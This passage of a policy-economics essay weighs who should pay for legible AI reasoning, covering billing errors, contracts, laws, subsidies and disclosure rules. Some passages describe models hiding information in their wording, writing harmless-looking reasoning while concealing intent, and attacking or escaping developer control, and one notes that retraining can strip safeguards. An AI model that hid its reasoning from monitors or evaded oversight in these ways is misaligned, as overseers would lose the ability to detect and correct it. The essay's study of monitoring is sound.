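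The customer estimated that OpenAI had charged about $320 for output over two days when the correct amount was about $36. The customer's explanation was that GPT-5.6 divided its reasoning into pieces of about 512 tokens, and the billing system added the running total again after each piece. For *R* reasoning tokens, this gives roughly

*billed output = R² ÷ 1,024 + 1.5 × R + answer*

The overcharge therefore grows faster than the reasoning. If this happened to the clerk's question, the 3,000-token version would be billed as about 13,600 output tokens and the 4,500-token version as about 26,800. The two bills would differ by about 13,200 tokens instead of 1,500.

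At least two other users reproduced the discrepancy. One got a bill for 18,124 tokens on a request with 3,624 reasoning tokens, which matches the explanation exactly. Another sent the same request to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and paid 12 cents for the first and 56 cents for the second.

In a separate thread, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a customer reported paying $250 for one query. The reasoning had stopped at the limit of 128,000 tokens, but the bill was for 16 million. Splitting the 128,000 tokens into 250 pieces of 512 and adding up the running total after each piece gives 16.06 million. The customer used the flex service, and at half of July's $30 price these tokens would cost about $241. Both figures are close enough to the customer's to suggest the same fault.

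All this is still the customers' analysis. A reply signed by Mark G., apparently from OpenAI's support staff, thanked the first customer, asked for request IDs and passed the case to a specialised team. By early August, OpenAI had not confirmed a cause or promised a refund in that thread. In the other thread, a customer complained that support had closed all their tickets. According to the first customer's account of a related discussion, *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, OpenAI had confirmed a different fault, in charges for cached text, and was calculating refunds.

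According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes audits based on mathematical proofs, misreported token counts leave no sign in a model's output. But the chess customer found that the reported totals were inconsistent with the itemised reasoning and the time each request took. If the largest bill had been correct, the model would have generated about 2,000 tokens per second for nearly four minutes, while the itemised counts implied 60 to 92 per second.

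A buyer can use the same timing check at no cost. If the clerk's answer takes 64 seconds and the provider reports 9,600 tokens, the model must have run at 150 tokens per second, twice its usual speed. This check can reveal a large accidental error, but a provider that wanted to cheat could make its records consistent and add a delay.

### Billing errors without any intent to cheat

Outlook Business, citing The Information, reports that the auditing start-up Vaudit reviewed $34 million of AI invoices from 60 companies between March and June 2026 and found an estimated $1.7 million in overcharges. Most involved Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The providers denied systematic errors but repaid about 80% of the disputed fees.

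The overcharges come to 5% of the amount invoiced, which would be $9,600 a month on the software firm's $192,000 bill. But companies that suspect a problem may be more likely to hire an auditor, and Vaudit benefits from finding errors. Vaudit's *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026) describes the company's work as comparing what customers used with what they were charged. That kind of audit can correct an invoice without showing whether the hidden reasoning was necessary or readable.

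Google has had billing errors too. A progress update in a forum thread about Gemini, *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)*, described work to identify affected users and correct their bills. It also described a fault in which billing caps had failed to stop the overcharges.

Mistakes can also favor customers. In November 2026, OpenAI undercounted most subscribers' use of GPT-6.2 during launch week. After the correction, they reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). OpenAI did not charge them for the uncounted use and gave many of them a one-time usage reset. Subscribers had little way of knowing that their use was being undercounted.

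### Who carries the risk of unexpectedly long reasoning

Even if the count is correct, a model may reason for much longer than the buyer expected. Suppose 10% of the clerk's million monthly questions need 20,000 reasoning tokens each instead of 4,500. The table compares the extra cost under four contracts, at a price of $40 and a computing cost of $16 per million output tokens.

| Contract | Buyer's extra payment | Change in provider's margin | Effect on the hard questions |
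|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | $62,000 | +$37,200 | All answered |
| Per token, capped at 8,000 tokens per request | $12,800 | +$7,680 | 100,000 left unanswered |
| Fixed price of 20 cents per task | $0 | −$24,800 | All answered |
| Commitment to spend $192,000 a month | $62,000 | +$37,200 | All answered |

Under a per-token contract, the buyer bears the whole risk. A cap on output limits the payment, but the buyer may pay 32 cents for a request that ends before the answer begins. Repeating the request with a higher cap would cost more than setting a high enough cap the first time. According to a reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a cap is only a limit, so the buyer doesn't pay for the unused part.

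The GPT-5.6 complaint shows why a buyer might also want a cap on the charge. One user set a limit of 16,384 tokens, which stopped the reasoning at the right point, but the record still showed 273,250 output tokens. A contract could bar the provider from charging for more tokens than the request allowed.

Businesses also need a limit on total spending across all requests. According to Tom's Hardware, a consultant told Axios that an unnamed client spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to set limits for its employees. The consultant is the only source for this story, but a per-token contract without a spending limit has no maximum bill.

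Committing to a minimum spend can earn a discount, which the table ignores, but the buyer may end up paying for output it doesn't need. If the reasoning became shorter and the software firm needed only $132,000 of output a month, it would still owe $192,000. The provider would keep the $60,000 saving each month until the firm found another use for the tokens or the contract ended. A buyer that expects models to become more concise should commit to less than it currently spends.

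With a fixed price per task, the provider bears the risk that reasoning runs long, until it can raise the price or refuse difficult work. The buyer and provider have to agree on what counts as a finished task, or the provider could save money by giving a worse answer. The buyer no longer needs to count tokens, but the provider has the same incentive as under a flat fee to replace readable reasoning with something cheaper.

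A buyer that wants both a fixed price and legible reasoning would have to specify legibility separately. An outside auditor could draw 1,000 random samples of raw reasoning each month and score them for legibility and coverage, using the scales Emmons and colleagues developed. If the samples were 4,800 tokens each, having a model read them at $8 per million input tokens would cost about $38, plus a little for the scores and the auditor's time.

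It is harder to persuade the provider to release the samples and to keep the score from becoming a target. Emmons and colleagues advise against training a model on these scores, but a financial penalty for low scores would give the provider a reason to do so.

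## Whether regulators or the public would pay

Buyers can secure legible reasoning by contract only if they are willing to pay for it, and many of the people it might protect aren't buyers. On those people's behalf, a government could require providers to keep reasoning legible and leave them to find the money, or it could pay part of the cost from public funds. As of December 2026, the main laws on advanced AI models in Europe and the United States do neither.

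### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice describes one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says providers may choose another. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

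The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, generally requires companies that sign it to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and to those models' chains of thought "if available". A company whose model reasons without text would still comply without handing any over. The code also lists monitoring hidden chains of thought and "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", but only as examples of methods a company might use.

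The code may still put indirect pressure on companies to keep reasoning readable. Before launching a model, a company has to explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. If the explanation relies on monitoring the model's reasoning, the company would need a new explanation for a successor with unreadable reasoning.

The provider pays for the evaluators' free access. If the evaluators asked 100,000 questions like the insurance clerk's, the computing would cost $7,680 at the $16 per million output tokens assumed earlier, including $2,400 for legibility.

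The AI Act separately requires "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for the businesses using them to interpret the output. An explanation of the output could meet that requirement even if nobody could follow the model's reasoning.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require legible reasoning. California's *SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm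 Davis Wright Tremaine.

A voluntary promise can become binding because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer that promised legible reasoning in its framework could still drop the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a large company. Dropping legible reasoning would save a provider $24,000 a month in computing on the claims program, so a provider with 42 customers of that size would save more than the maximum penalty in a month.

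Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers do. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer must pay the auditor a fee that doesn't depend on the result, as well as a share of the state's administrative costs. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, so it could check whether a developer kept a promise of legible reasoning, but couldn't require the developer to make that promise.

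Audits and administrative fees are mostly fixed costs, which don't grow with the number of tokens a model generates. In standard economic theory, a fixed cost doesn't change the most profitable price, so the developer's owners bear it unless it drives some developers out of the market. A bill of $5 million a year, for example, would be 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and about 0.015% for one earning at Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026.

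Congress has not passed any of the bills on advanced AI that its members proposed in 2026. If it passed one, developers might not have to pay for separate state and federal compliance work, because the Illinois law lets them follow federal rules that the state considers equivalent.

SB 53 comes closest to putting public money into computing. If the state sets aside funds, it calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research. Researchers could use the cluster to study legible reasoning, but it wouldn't cover anyone's token bill.

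### The case for public money

One argument for public funding is that readable reasoning protects people who don't pay for it. For example, the attack on Hugging Face harmed a company that wasn't the one running the models, and monitoring would probably have caught it.

Readable reasoning protects the public only to the extent that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman point out that a model can invent a justification afterwards. It can also need to write the text to get the answer even though the words don't describe the computation, or it can hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three problems.

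Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning while keeping the incriminating part inside the network, and that some dangerous actions take little reasoning. They argue that monitoring is most reliable for tasks that are too hard to do without written reasoning, which probably include escaping a developer's control or sabotaging the developer's work.

Models need a chain of thought for fewer and fewer tasks. OpenAI reports that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without one "is greatly expanded". A government that agreed to pay for readable reasoning for five years might therefore get less protection each year for the same money.

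Even if buyers pay only for their own benefit, developers have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable. They use it to find faults in their models, and an attack by one of those models can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. If courts made developers pay for all the harm their models caused, developers would treat outsiders' losses as their own, and the public wouldn't need to contribute to the cost of readable reasoning.

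Liability is less effective when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, or when nobody can prove which model was responsible. It could also discourage companies from making reasoning readable, because a readable record of a model planning an attack would help the victim sue the company.

The market may supply enough readable reasoning even if it benefits outsiders and buyers ignore that benefit. The leading providers already sell models with mostly readable reasoning, so a subsidy today would mostly pay for something they already do.

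Once a cheaper alternative to readable reasoning appears, developers may face a coordination problem. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain that everyone might prefer readable reasoning, but each developer fears losing business to rivals that abandon it. They argue that the right response depends on how large the "monitorability tax", the extra cost of keeping reasoning readable, is compared with the benefit to society. A voluntary agreement might be enough if the cost is small, but a large cost would probably require a law or an international agreement.

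Finally, public action has to cost less than the harm it prevents. Suppose models answer a billion questions like the clerk's every month. At 2.4 cents of extra computing per question, legible reasoning would cost $288 million a year. Under SB 53, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage counts as catastrophic. If preventing such incidents were the only benefit, legible reasoning would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by about 29 percentage points, or of a $10 billion incident by about 3, to justify its cost, and nobody has measured whether it does.

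Raising the money through taxes has a further cost, because taxes discourage work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy $1.30, raising $288 million would cost it $374 million. The money might also prevent more harm if the government spent it on other safeguards. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to preserve today's form of written reasoning could rule out better methods, such as training that corrects the reasoning directly.

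### How much buyers value legibility

The burden of a mandate depends on how much buyers value what it provides. The economist Lawrence Summers made this argument in *Some Simple Economics of Mandated Benefits* (1989) about laws that require employers to provide benefits such as health insurance. If workers value the insurance at what it costs, they accept wages lower by that amount, and employers hire as many people as before. If workers think the insurance is worthless, the requirement works like a tax on employment.

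Legible reasoning can take the place of the insurance, with providers as the employers and buyers as the workers. In a competitive market, the burden per question is

*buyer's loss = pass-through rate × (cost − value to the buyer)*

*provider's loss = (1 − pass-through rate) × (cost − value to the buyer)*

The table uses the earlier pass-through rate of 0.8 and a computing cost of 2.4 cents per question.

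| Value to the buyer | Price increase | Buyer's net loss | Provider's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 1.92 cents | 1.92 cents | 0.48 cents |
| 1.2 cents | 2.16 cents | 0.96 cents | 0.24 cents |
| 2.4 cents | 2.40 cents | 0 | 0 |
| 3 cents | 2.52 cents | Gain of 0.48 cents | Gain of 0.12 cents |

The price rises most when buyers most value readable reasoning, because they are willing to pay for it. A large price increase after a mandate therefore doesn't show that buyers are worse off.

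If buyers valued legible reasoning at 3 cents, providers should be willing to sell it without a mandate. But they might not be able to, because customers can't see the reasoning and so can't tell whether it is legible. Summers argued that a market might also fail to provide insurance that workers want, because a generous plan attracts the people most likely to claim. In either case, a mandate could help buyers as well as outsiders, though someone would need to check compliance with a mandate for legible reasoning.

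Benefits to outsiders can justify a mandate that leaves buyers and providers worse off. Suppose making an answer's reasoning readable costs 2.4 cents in computing and is worth 1.2 cents to the buyer and 2 cents to everyone else. The total benefit of 3.2 cents exceeds the cost, but the buyer and provider together lose 1.2 cents. A public payment of 1.2 cents, half the computing cost, would compensate them. If the buyer saw no value in readable reasoning, the total benefit would be only 2 cents, and neither a mandate nor a subsidy would be worthwhile.

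Summers also pointed out that a minimum wage can stop wages from falling to pay for a new benefit, so employers hire fewer people instead. Long fixed-price contracts could similarly stop AI providers from raising prices to pay for legible reasoning. A provider that had promised the software firm a price per task would bear the full 2.4 cents until the contract ended, even if the firm would have paid more for legible reasoning.

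### Five ways to share the cost

| Policy | Who pays first | Who ends up bearing the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Providers | Buyers and providers, reduced by what buyers think legibility is worth |
| Subsidy or tax credit | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Public purchasing at a premium | Public agencies | Taxpayers, and others if the premium is too low |
| Fee on developers | Developers | Their owners if the fee is fixed, mostly buyers if it rises with use |
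| Disclosure rules | Developers | Their owners, for testing and reporting only |

A mandate would keep the providers it covered from undercutting one another with unreadable reasoning, but its requirements would be hard to define. If the law required only a readable account of each answer, a provider could let its model reason illegibly and have a small model write a plausible account afterwards. On the assumptions used earlier, a 940-token account from a model priced like Gemini 4 Hydrogen would cost about 0.3 cents in computing, compared with 2.4 cents for reasoning that was legible from the start.

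A subsidy has to be based on something the government can measure. Providers already count reasoning tokens for billing, but a subsidy covering the computing cost of every reasoning token would pay 7.2 cents for the clerk's question, three times the legibility overhead, and would reward providers for padding their reasoning. A flat payment of 2.4 cents per question avoids both problems but requires the government to estimate the overhead. If providers would have kept their reasoning legible anyway, the payment would make outsiders no safer. Taxpayers would spend 2.4 cents per question, of which 1.92 cents would go to buyers through lower prices and 0.48 cents to providers.

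A tax credit might not influence some developers. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, and a company without taxable profit gains nothing immediately from an ordinary credit. To benefit such a company, the government would have to pay the credit in cash or let the company use it in a later year.

Public agencies could instead pay extra for legible reasoning when they buy AI services. How much this achieves depends on whether the provider uses the same model for everyone. Suppose a provider answers 200 million questions a month, 10 million of them from public agencies. A premium of 2.4 cents per question would cover the extra computing for the agencies' own questions. To cover it for all 200 million, the agencies would have to pay a premium of 48 cents per question, compared with a total cost of 13.2 cents for the unreadable version. A smaller premium might still persuade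 the provider to use the readable model for everyone if a separate, unreadable model would be expensive to maintain.

A fee could fund supervision, as in Illinois, or it could apply only to unreadable reasoning. Suppose the government charged 2 cents for each answer with unreadable reasoning, equal to the benefit outsiders would lose. If buyers valued readability at 1.2 cents per answer, a provider that dropped it would save 2.4 cents of computing but pay the 2-cent fee and have to lower its price by 1.2 cents. It would be 0.8 cents worse off, so it would keep its reasoning readable and owe no fee. If buyers placed no value on readability, the provider would gain 0.4 cents by dropping it. That would be the better outcome in this example, because readability would cost 2.4 cents and be worth only 2 cents to everyone combined.

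### Supervision paid for by the companies

American drug companies have helped pay for the review of new drugs since 1992. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.3 million for an application that included clinical data, and half as much for one that didn't. Companies also paid about $400,000 a year for each approved prescription drug covered by the scheme. Industry fees fund roughly two thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, such as reviewing 90% of standard applications within ten months. Small companies can have the fee waived on their first application.

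Large AI developers could afford a similar fee. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies split an agency's annual budget of $50 million equally, each would pay $5 million. At Gemini 4 Hydrogen's list price, a tenth of that budget would pay for a small model to read nearly 700 million answers like the clerk's, including their reasoning. The agency would probably spend much more on staff to investigate what the model flagged.

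The fees would pay only for checking. Drug companies pay for their own clinical trials, which typically cost far more than the application fee, and AI providers would likewise have to pay for generating the readable reasoning.

The FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years before Congress renews them, and critics argue that depending on this money may make the agency too accommodating. The Illinois system has a more direct conflict of interest because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, but it may still hope to be rehired the next year. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the technical expertise and the independence required, which could make audits expensive at first.

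### What disclosure would reveal

Disclosure rules would cost developers much less than a mandate because developers could report that their models' reasoning was becoming unreadable and continue as before. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report on five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. They scored 21 candidate measures for informativeness and practicality, then chose one main measure for each condition. They also graded what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose, and gave all three the same grades.

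| Condition | What developers would disclose | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for hard tasks | Raw reasoning and details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score | Partial |
| The reasoning reflects what the model does | Results from several faithfulness tests | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour it misses | Partial |
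| Reading the reasoning helps | The improvement over watching actions alone | Full |

Each company may hesitate to pay for monitorability unless it knows its rivals are paying too, and Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would reassure them. Disclosure would also make a decline in monitorability embarrassing, but embarrassment would not necessarily stop a company from releasing a model. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, attracted considerable criticism, and released it anyway.

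Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, because that would make it easier for developers to train their models specifically to pass them. But if each company chooses its own tests, outsiders can't easily compare the results, which is already a problem with current disclosures.

None of the five disclosures would show how much extra computing legible reasoning takes. The 21 candidates included computing per reasoning token, which tied for the highest score in the last category. Davies and Bearman instead chose the improvement from reading the reasoning, because it directly measures the value of monitoring. That makes sense for tracking safety, but a government setting a subsidy would also need to know the overhead.

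The non-profit Redwood Research wants developers to report externally verified information about how much their models can reason without writing anything down, using a measure called "opaque serial depth". This wouldn't put a price on readable reasoning, but it could help show whether developers were moving towards cheaper, unwritten reasoning, which would make readable reasoning an extra cost.

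The industry has a voluntary version of these proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers create standard tests and publish the results where appropriate. It also advises against training reasoning to "look nice", but only "all else equal". A developer could use that condition to justify ignoring the advice whenever following it would cost money or reduce performance.

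### Models that a mandate would miss

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them. Fifteen of them, including chain-of-thought monitoring, rely on technology that is already in commercial use. Ansari also assesses each method against twelve kinds of adversary, who differ in capability and in whether they develop, deploy, modify or only use the model. Chain-of-thought monitoring is adequate against two, partly effective against five and inadequate against five.

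Laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing can miss models that reason at length. According to Ansari, a model that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if it reasons for longer on each question. It would then fall below the thresholds in both Europe and the three American states. A mandate to keep reasoning legible could therefore miss the models that rely most on written reasoning.

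Developers of open-weight models can meet the EU code's requirement to give evaluators access at almost no extra cost, because publishing the weights counts as access. But anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to reason in shorthand and run it privately, without a provider to monitor it. Ansari finds that retraining can remove safeguards built into a model, although safeguards on the platform that runs it may survive.

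A mandate could reach some foreign developers. The Illinois law applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate their models at least partly in the state, wherever they are based. Collecting a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States would be difficult, but a government could make cloud companies responsible for the models they resell. Those companies would pay to check foreign models and probably recover some of the cost from customers. Such a rule would not cover a business that ran a foreign open-weight model on its own chips. Ansari finds none of the twenty methods adequate against a highly capable government.

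The higher price of legible reasoning might not drive many customers to open models. For buyers who placed no value on legibility, a mandate would amount to a price increase of about 15% on the clerk's question, under the earlier assumptions. Customers who buy closed models despite their much higher prices evidently don't choose on price alone. People who wanted to avoid monitoring would have more reason to switch, and they may include the people regulators most want to watch.

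Under the EU code's rules on theft, a company doesn't have to protect a model if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The same exemption would make less sense for legible reasoning, because a closed model can still misbehave when a better open one exists, and its provider can still catch the misbehavior by reading its reasoning.

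Public money could help with open-weight models in a way that a mandate can't. A government could pay a developer to train a good open-weight model that reasons legibly, and everyone who downloaded it would start with readable reasoning. The government would pay once for training instead of for every question. Whoever ran the model would still pay for the extra tokens, and could retrain it to avoid that cost.
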